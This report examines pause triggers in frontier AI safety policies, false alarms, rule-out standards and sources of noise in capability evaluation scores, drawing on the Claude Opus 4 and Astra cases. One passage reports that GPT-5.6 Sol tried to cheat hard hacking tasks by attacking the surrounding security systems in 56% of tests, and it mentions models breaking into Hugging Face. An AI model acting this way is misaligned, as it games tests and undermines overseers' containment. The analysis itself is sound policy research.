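# False alarms and the cost of automatic pauses triggered by noisy AI risk indicators

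## Risk indicators, hard triggers and the argument from false alarms

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Many of these companies have published safety policies that link the test results to precautions. Some of these policies, and some outside proposals, also require a company to pause training or delay release if a result reaches a set limit before the precautions are ready. Because the tests are imprecise, a harmless model can reach the limit, and the company then halts expensive work unnecessarily. One worry is that after a few false alarms, people would dismiss the next alarm, or the company would raise the limit to make alarms less frequent.

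### A worked example

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give a fictional rule that has all the parts in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, the developer must keep it under "cyber security level 3". This grade, from the research organisation RAND, means security strong enough to deter hacking groups without state backing from stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). The rule is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot provide this security must pause development until it can.

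The Cybench score here is a *risk indicator*, a measured quantity used as a sign of how dangerous an AI system or activity is. The 60% is the *trigger level*, the value at which a stated response is due. A *pause* is a temporary stop to some or all training, testing, internal use or release of a model. Campos and colleagues also mention indicators from the outside world, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. A count of alerts from a monitoring system could also be an indicator.

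Most developers have nevertheless chosen to measure capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind but an indirect proxy for risk. Capability and risk can differ widely. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes malicious code which basic security software would catch. The model has a worrying capability but would probably do no damage on a monitored network. Campos and colleagues concede that tying a score to a sum of money, as their own example does, remains hard.

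Suppose a model scores 61%. Under a *hard trigger*, the pause follows without a fresh decision on whether to respond. Alternatively, managers could consider the score alongside other evidence and then decide. Gekker and colleagues want test designers to decide early whether results will go to experts or produce an automatic verdict, and they choose experts in their own running example. They still want everyone to agree on the threshold beforehand, because arguing about it does much more harm once the result is in.

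Company policies mostly let managers decide whether to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that most pause commitments used wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that executives usually had the final say. Stricter proposals come from outside these policies. One forum post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* (2026), proposes halting development once an independent body judges that a model's "time horizon" has passed two months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A good researcher takes about two months to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts.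 The post concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and puts more weight on having a number at all.

There is a limit to how hard a voluntary trigger can be, because the developer can change it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. On that view, a trigger is hard only if someone other than the developer controls the rule.

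Pauses also differ in what they stop. A pause in training keeps a model from becoming more capable. A pause in internal use stops the company's own staff and automated systems from using the model, perhaps long before any customer has seen it. A pause in release keeps the model from customers but lets research continue. Under OpenAI's first safety framework, as Holden Karnofsky described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a model still rated "high" after safeguards could not be released to users, and one still rated "critical" could not be developed further. OpenAI paused some development for two weeks in 2026 after rating an unreleased model "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

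### Four possible outcomes

A test of this kind has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it indicates a dangerous ability and whether the model really has that ability. Nobody can directly observe whether the model has it.

| | The model has the dangerous ability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reaches the trigger level** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **Score stays below it** | Miss | Correct silence |

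A *spurious pause* is a pause caused by a false alarm. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless models that set off the trigger. It does not measure how many of the tested models are harmless.

Scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Karnofsky's primer mentions models that do well because they memorised similar tasks during training, and models that do badly because the testers prompted them poorly or gave them too few tools. Lowering the trigger level catches more models that have a dangerous ability, but it also stops more that do not. The primer suggested erring towards a lower trigger. Since most tests are easier than the real task of concern, a developer could leave a buffer and respond when the results suggest that a dangerous ability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present.

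### Where the idea came from

Companies have since rewritten the policies described in the documents from 2023 and 2024, but most of the vocabulary dates from those years. Painter, METR's policy director, traces the core idea to work at METR in early 2023. A developer would name in advance the abilities it could not yet handle safely, say what protections each would require, and halt further development if a model gained one of those abilities before the required protections were in place. Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023.

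Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, popularised the name *if-then commitments*. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, precautions Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. In the primer's main example, the capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (a footnote suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

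Much of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous models soon and people who never expected them could sign the same document, because the sceptics, if right, would pay for little more than some testing. Painter made the same case in 2025. False alarms undermine this bargain by imposing costly pauses on the sceptics even when they are right.

Also in September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would reach across companies. It had five steps:

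1. Developers, or outside auditors, test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the capability and puts safety measures in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

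The pause in this scheme covered training and fine-tuning, deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett described four ways of running it: public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. They thought a shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and eventually wanted a legal requirement. They wrote that the threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but also that it was crucial to avoid misses. They left open how to balance these two aims, which are in tension in the table above. The balance matters more in their scheme than in a single company's policy because one false alarm could stop several companies at once.

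The third strand comes from corporate risk management, where firms track *key risk indicators*, measurable signals that stand in for a risk too diffuse to measure directly. Campos and colleagues applied these to AI in 2025. They pair each indicator with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the precautions work, and set a threshold for both. The thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer or, preferably, a regulator is willing to accept. Any two of these three values determine the third. In the Cybench example, a developer that wanted a lower chance of damage would need either better security at a score of 60% or a trigger below 60%. A trigger level chosen this way is an estimate based on other estimates, including expert guesses about how much a model with a given score would help a criminal group.

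### The argument from false alarms

The case against hard triggers runs as follows.

1. Scores near the trigger level are noisy, so some crossings are false.
2. Repeated testing makes false crossings frequent.
3. Needless pauses cost more than the rule saves.
4. False alarms weaken people's response to later alarms.
5. The cost and the weakened response lead to looser triggers.

**Conclusion:** hard triggers on noisy indicators end up protecting less than they promise.

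This argument combines separate points, and none of the writers discussed here states all of them. Several come from people who favour triggers and were listing the drawbacks.

The most direct testimony about noise comes from a developer, Anthropic (2026), which reported that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic switched on stricter protections in May 2025 for this reason and that more than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. This complaint differs slightly from the one in the first premise. A noisy score changes when the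 test is repeated, whereas Anthropic's models would presumably keep passing, and the doubt is about what a pass means. The forum post on independent evaluators comes closer to the first premise. One of OpenAI's triggers for AI that improves itself is a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months, and the post's author suspects that a change of that size could already be within measurement error.

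The second premise comes from statistics rather than from any of these writers, but it builds on a recommendation by Campos and colleagues. They want developers to repeat their tests throughout training and after release, at intervals set by both the growth in computing power and the calendar, so that a model doesn't cross a threshold unnoticed, which would be a miss. But every extra test also gives a harmless model another chance to cross it by chance.

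More has been written about cost, though nobody cited here does the calculation. Alaga and Schuett expected that a pause could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars in revenue and weaken their market position. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) considered a tripwire good if its precautions prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits lost to delay. Karnofsky called this a high bar and looked for threats with at least a substantial likelihood of $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of $100 billion. With that much at stake, a rule could trigger many needless pauses and still prevent more damage than it costs. The third premise therefore needs figures for both the cost of pauses and the damage they prevent, not just the general observation that pauses are expensive.

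The fourth premise is that false alarms can erode trust, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Alaga and Schuett cite the fable and argue that if warnings run ahead of what models can visibly do, people may discount later warnings that are justified. Gekker and colleagues make a narrower point, that an over-strict test may have lost people's trust by the time a real risk emerges. In Karnofsky's 2026 essay, a company slows down alone, cannot prove the danger, and looks to everyone else as if it were crying wolf. Its alarm might even be correct, and the damage would come from the lack of proof. The audiences also differ, so politicians and the public might grow cynical while the engineers who read the test results stay alert, or the reverse.

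Karnofsky's essay is again the main source for the last step of the argument, that costs lead to looser triggers. He warns that rigid commitments imposing heavy business costs for a modest gain in safety invite backlash and damage the credibility of safety policies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), relay a related argument from Anthropic that because reaching a threshold would set off very costly measures or even a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Such an incentive can weaken a trigger even if nobody edits its text. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind made some commitments vaguer without a clear justification. They could not tell whether the companies had learned something or were backing away from their commitments, and their comparison does not connect the changes to false alarms.

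If only the first three premises hold, the drawbacks of hard triggers outweigh their benefits, but the triggers still provide the protection they are meant to. The conclusion depends on the fourth and fifth premises, that people or companies change their behaviour. The fifth could be true for reasons that have little to do with false alarms. A correct alarm can stop work for just as long as a false one, so a company that wants to avoid the expense has a motive to loosen the trigger in either case. To show that false alarms are responsible, one would have to show that companies loosen triggers more readily after a false alarm than after a correct one.

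## When a pause counts as a false alarm

A false alarm occurs when an indicator crosses the trigger level but the condition the developer wants to detect is absent. People who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a particular pause was a false alarm, because they have different conditions in mind. In the Cybench example, the condition could be a true score of at least 60%, an ability to break into real computer systems, or a yearly chance above 1% that someone uses the model to do $500 million of damage.

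### Score, capability and harm

Suppose the model that scored 61% takes the test fifty more times and averages 61%. The developer cannot provide the required security, so it pauses. The alarm is correct about the score. Suppose also that ordinary security software would catch the model's attack code, as in Gekker and colleagues' example, and that criminal groups already have better tools. The yearly chance of $500 million in damage is then far below 1%, with or without the pause, so the alarm is false about harm. Whether it is correct about capability depends on how the capability is defined, because the model can break into systems, but not well-defended ones.

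An alarm is false only if the risk was below the tolerance when the alarm was raised. If a model carries a 5% chance of disaster each year, and that exceeds the tolerance, the alarm is correct even though nothing will happen in nineteen years out of twenty. The risk depends partly on factors outside the model, including who gets access and how well the targets defend themselves. Restrictions can also do some harm. When OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of its Astra model in September 2026, it acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

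Company rules mostly treat capability as the condition to be detected. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version in force from May 2025), a threshold is a level of capability, and test results are evidence about whether a model has reached it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and a group of company leaders weighs the scores with other evidence before recommending a decision. Under these rules, a high score from a model without the capability is a false alarm, even if the score is accurate. Asking about harm is more useful for judging whether the company chose the right threshold, because a developer could detect a capability perfectly and still pause needlessly if the capability was never dangerous.

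### Four cases that look alike

From outside, the following cases look the same. The trigger trips, the company stops work and nothing bad happens.

The simplest kind of false alarm comes from measurement error. A model whose long-run average is 57% scores 61% by chance, which is enough to trigger a pause. This is a false alarm unless the model has the dangerous ability anyway, in which case the alarm is right by luck. Repeating the test will usually expose the error.

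Repeating a test does not help when the result is accurate but the indicator tracks danger poorly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the score was inflated because the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and broke in through that one. The score accurately counted Astra's successes, and a second run would probably have matched it, but it was weaker evidence that Astra could attack software with no published flaws. If a model triggers a pause this way and lacks that capability, the alarm is false, though other evidence showed that Astra had it. These false alarms may be more troublesome than those caused by measurement error, because eliminating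 them requires a better test.

An early alarm is harder to classify. Suppose the trigger trips in May, when the model lacks the capability, and the capability arrives in September. It may arrive in the same model because users find better prompts or connect it to better tools, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. It may instead arrive in a successor, in which case delaying the first model's release protected nobody, although any security work done in the meantime was useful. Models keep improving, so a developer that waits long enough can excuse almost any false alarm as an early one. A fair rule would set in advance how early an alarm can come and still count as correct. If the precautions take six months to build, an alarm that comes up to six months early should count as correct, and one that comes three years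 early should count as false.

The remaining case is a pause triggered within a deliberate safety margin. A developer that worries about models scoring 70% might set the trigger at 60% and then see a model score 63%. Anthropic's 2025 policy included such margins, requiring testers to leave headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model and improved it. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, the company checked for an easier milestone, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that passes this milestone may be nowhere near replacing a researcher.

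A trip inside the margin is not a false alarm, because the developer set the trigger to detect models that were getting close, and this model was close. A fuel light that comes on with fifty kilometres left in the tank is working properly. The pause is still as disruptive as a spurious one, so a critic should count it among the drawbacks of hard triggers, but not as evidence that the indicators are noisy.

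### The rule-out standard

So far the alarms have needed some sign of danger. Under a *rule-out standard*, the developer treats a model as dangerous unless the evidence shows that it is below the trigger level. Anthropic used this standard in 2025. To keep a substantially more capable model under its ordinary protections, the company had to:

1. map the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model;
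2. run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
3. show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from it, even without its safety training;
4. forecast whether more training or better techniques would change the results before the next full round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

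A single gap in the case that a model is safe is enough to trigger the standard. Even if the model is harmless, the testers may have too few results, use a test so easy that harmless models pass it, or run out of time, since Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. The noisier the test, the further below the threshold a model must score to be cleared. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The standard produces more false alarms but fewer misses, which is sensible where a miss could kill many people and the response is not too burdensome.

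It is better to judge rule-out alarms like any others. If the model was well below the threshold, even with the margin included, the alarm was false, although the company was truthful in saying it could not rule out the danger. The company had agreed beforehand to accept some false alarms. One could argue that a rule-out alarm can never be false, because the company claims only that it lacks proof of safety, which is true. But by that reasoning, a company that did no testing would trigger an alarm every time, and none of those alarms would count as false.

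OpenAI applies the same standard to single alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and testing and pages staff if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some of these pauses will presumably last only until the check is finished.

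### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Under its policy, Anthropic grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels, and until May 2025 it had released every model under level 2, or ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it.

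Anthropic knew that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related test tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who had tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 reported that it behaved in a fundamentally different way from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had also run trials in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, with and without the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the help novices got from the model contributed to the decision. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

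The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic activated stronger protections for Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to put its next top model under them, whether or not it had found them necessary by then, because it wanted to have them ready early and learn from running them. To that extent the activation was a planned exercise and shouldn't be called a false alarm, even if Opus 4 was harmless.

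Anthropic released Opus 4 with added safeguards instead of pausing it. Programs called classifiers monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The safeguards added to the company's computing expenses, and the classifiers blocked some users' legitimate questions by mistake. Anthropic kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

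Later evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Only 11% of the participants used Opus 4, so the result is about that generation of models, not Opus 4 alone.

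In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks with AI models or with only the internet. The models included Opus 4, and the safety classifiers were off. The main measure was whether a participant could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. In the AI group 5.2% did all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Pooling the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

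So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, since more skilled users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

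The alarm was therefore correct about the test scores. Whether it was correct about capability is unresolved, though the laboratory trial is some evidence that it was false. Anthropic was still undecided more than nine months later, a state it came to call a "zone of ambiguity". More data might not end the dispute, because the threshold is "significant" help and nobody defined that word with a number. If the true figure were 1.4, one reader could call it significant and another negligible.

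### Astra in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It used almost the same words as Anthropic and got an answer within four weeks. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", the level below.

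The evidence at that point was a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of jobs were still on hold. (It had separately paused training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, an Axios article, reports that a White House official confirmed the company had told the US government it planned to delay the release.

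OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Because the company had doubts about ExploitBench, it had built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws in the process.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with few privileges.

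Outside testing gave a less clear result. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The August alarm still looks correct about capability, because the attack on the public version of the browser is close to what the threshold describes. But two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory could fall short of "many hardened real-world critical systems" if the phrase is read strictly. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

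The difference in speed between the two cases is probably due more to the subject than to the companies. Testers can have a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and know within days whether it got in. Testing whether a model helps novices make a weapon takes volunteers and months of work, and nobody can ethically let the volunteers finish a real weapon.

### Checking an alarm when nothing happens

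If no harm follows a pause or a safeguard, we can't tell whether the measure prevented the harm or the alarm was false. OpenAI accepts in its framework that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred, so it has no record of past disasters to compare against.

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a poor way to find out whether an alarm was false. Suppose that a real alarm means a 5% chance of disaster each year without safeguards and 0.5% with them, while a false alarm means no chance. With the safeguards on, a quiet year has a probability of 99.5% if the alarm was real and 100% if it was false. An observer who started at even odds would still be 49.9% confident that the alarm was real after one quiet year, and it would take about 138 such years to halve the odds. Even with the safeguards off, it would take about 14, so a few uneventful years after a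 company lifts its precautions are only weak evidence that the alarm was false.

The question about capability is much easier to settle, because testers can assign the dangerous task, or a stand-in for it, under supervision and see who or what completes it. OpenAI had Astra attack a real browser, and Hong and colleagues had novices attempt the main steps of making a virus. A pause gives the developer time for such tests. Outside testers matter because a company that has just halted expensive work has a stake in the results.

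Tests can also cover some of the steps between a capability and actual harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. It also gave models very hard hacking tasks in which they could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This suggests that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to start an attack by itself, although OpenAI later cautioned that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable. The hacking tests did not measure what a criminal could do with Astra.

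The most direct evidence of whether an alarm was real is a record of what people tried to do. Anthropic monitors harmful conversations and pays outside firms to watch criminal forums for ways around its safeguards. If the logs contained repeated attempts by knowledgeable people to get help with a biological weapon, and the classifiers had stopped them, the case that the alarm was real would be much stronger. An empty log would be weaker evidence that the alarm was false, because a careful attacker might have gone to another company's model. Outsiders would need access to the logs to check either finding.

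Another developer might also release an equally capable model with weaker protections. Serious misuse of that model would be good evidence that the first company's alarm was real, provided the attackers needed the capability that triggered the alarm and could not have used older tools instead.

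## Measurement noise in AI evaluation scores

The argument from false alarms starts from the claim that scores near the trigger level are noisy, so measurement error pushes some of them over it and causes false alarms. How much this matters depends on the size and direction of the errors, since an error that lowers a score can cause a missed alarm but not a false one.

Some errors are random. They change whenever a tester picks new questions or runs the model again, and they tend to cancel out over many questions. Other errors are systematic, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy, and repeating the measurement does not correct them.

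### The choice and number of test items

A test contains a small sample of the tasks its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a model's true score as its average over that larger, unseen pool. A different sample would give a somewhat higher or lower result. If the model simply passes or fails each task, the typical size of this error is the *standard error*:

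SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of independent items. About two-thirds of samples give a score within one standard error of the true score, and about 95% give a score within two standard errors.

Suppose the trigger level is 60% and a harmless model has a true score of 55%. With 200 independent items, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 3.5 points. The trigger is 5 points, or 1.42 standard errors, above the true score, so the false-positive rate is about 8%, assuming a normal distribution. For a harmless model with a true score of 50%, the rate is only about 0.2%.

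Test items are often related. If five hacking exercises involve the same web server, a model that knows the server well may pass all five, so they provide less information than five unrelated exercises. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for items that succeed or fail together:

SE(related) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers all pairs of different items within the same group, counting each pair in both orders. The score on item i is sᵢ, and s̄ is the average score. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25 between items in a group, the variance (the square of the standard error) doubles. In the example, the standard error rises to about 5 points and the false-positive rate to about 16%.

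Doubling the variance makes the standard error 1.41 times as large. When Miller applied the correction to three popular tests, the standard errors grew by factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. The largest increase would raise the false-positive rate in the example to about 32%.

With 800 independent items, the standard error is half as large as with 200, and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.2%. But difficult tests tend to be short because good tasks are expensive to write. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, has 89 tasks. According to *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a forum post, 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs in the benchmark's ranking were too close to separate once the analysis allowed for the choice of tasks. ExploitBench, which OpenAI used on Astra, has 41 items. On a test that short, a model with a true score of 55% would reach 60% about a quarter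 of the time.

The formula becomes unreliable when a test has few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 items, error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every item, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Astra, for example, solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a range of zero to about 35% for Astra's true pass rate on such challenges.

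### Run-to-run randomness

The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and settings, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was as high as 1.8 points. Runs still differed at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove chance from the model's choice of words.

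Newer models show similar variation. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up programs, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, and one model, Hy4-Preview, scored from 32.7% to 40.2%. A steady total can hide a lot of variation in individual tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times, 16 of 32 test points switched between pass and fail, but the standard deviation of the overall quality score was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

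The standard error in the worked example already includes this randomness, so adding it again would count it twice. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces the variance from run-to-run randomness but not the variance from the choice of items. In an illustration by Miller where difficulty is evenly spread, run-to-run randomness makes up two-thirds of the variance, and four runs per item halve the total. That would lower the false-positive rate in the example from about 8% to about 2%. Testing 800 different items once each takes the same number of runs and would lower the rate to 0.2%.

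If a pause rule sets a threshold on a fixed list of tasks, such as a score of 60% on Cybench, the choice of tasks adds no random error. Enough runs would then measure the score almost exactly, but they would not show whether those tasks represent the dangerous ability.

An average can also be the wrong number to compare with the trigger. One model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts. An attacker who can easily retry benefits from the higher rate, so a trigger based on the average could fail to fire when the risk is high.

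### The same model under a rule-out standard

A rule-out standard requires the developer to show with 95% confidence that the model is below the trigger level of 60%. The model's score must therefore stay under 60% after adding 1.645 standard errors, which with 200 independent items means scoring below about 54%. The model in the example has a true score of 55%, so it fails the standard more often than not.

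| Test | Standard error | False-positive rate, ordinary trigger | Score needed under rule-out standard | False-positive rate, rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent items | 3.5 points | 8% | Below 54% | 59% |
| 200 related items, variance doubled | 5.0 points | 16% | Below 52% | 74% |
| 800 independent items | 1.8 points | 0.2% | Below 57% | 11% |

A model would need a true score of no more than about 48% to pass the rule-out standard 95% of the time on a 200-item test. But a dangerous model with a true score of 65% would pass that standard less than 0.1% of the time, whereas it would score below the ordinary trigger about 7% of the time.

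How often noise causes false alarms depends heavily on the pause rule. The same test of the same model gives a false alarm rate of 8% or 59%, depending on whether the rule requires evidence of risk to pause or evidence of safety to continue.

### Grading mistakes

Grading mistakes can shift scores by much more than 5 points in either direction. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overstated ability by 31 points because its checks were too weak. Scores on the Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, were 28 points too low. In a test of booking-related customer service, a program that returned only empty answers passed 38% of the tasks. Corrections to CVE-Bench, a hacking test and the most relevant of these cases for safety triggers, reduced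 overestimation by 33 points.

Errors in Terminal-Bench 2.0 mostly lowered scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks, even though people and AI models had checked the test extensively before its release. Repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points, usually upwards. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the old grading code had rejected valid solutions. The two weakest systems' scores fell, partly because some repairs made tasks stricter.

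Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures and judged that 15.3% had been scored wrongly. In 10.7% of the 150, the AI system had completed the task, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. If 10.7% of another model's recorded failures were also completed tasks, a recorded score of 57% would rise to nearly 62% when corrected, enough to trip the trigger. But the audit did not look for wrongly recorded successes, so it cannot show whether the scores were too low overall.

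AI graders can make the opposite mistake and accept failed attempts. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one grader accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on which AI system made them. At the higher rate, a model with a true score of 55% would score about 63%, assuming the grader also accepted all of its successes. The graders tended to accept more failures from stronger systems, which is worrying because strong models are the ones likely to be near a trigger. However, differences in the tasks explained part of this pattern, and the study covered only four systems.

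A longer test does not correct a faulty grader. If a grader adds b points to every model's expected score, the average squared error is b² plus the squared standard error. Adding items shrinks the second term but leaves b² unchanged. Suppose the grader adds 6 points, so that the model with a true score of 55% scores 61% on average. It trips the trigger about 61% of the time with 200 items, 72% with 800, and 88% with 3,200. The extra items make a false alarm more likely because scores cluster more tightly around the inflated average.

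### Prompts, tools and time limits

*Elicitation* is testers' term for getting a model to show what it can do. On a simple test, the wording of the prompt may matter little. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a 198-question science test on which one model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperature settings. The difference was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

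The software that lets a model run commands and edit files affects scores more. On a programming test, Epoch AI found that changing this software moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two such set-ups for GPT-5.4. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed more time, so the slower set-up had mainly been running out of time.

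The UK AI Security Institute measured how test scores change when models can generate more text while working on a problem (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Raising the allowance beyond the usual limits added an average of about 12 points on each of two tests, one of advanced mathematics and one of expert knowledge, but about 1 point or less on two programming tests and a medical test. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the highest allowance, so the results don't show the best they could do.

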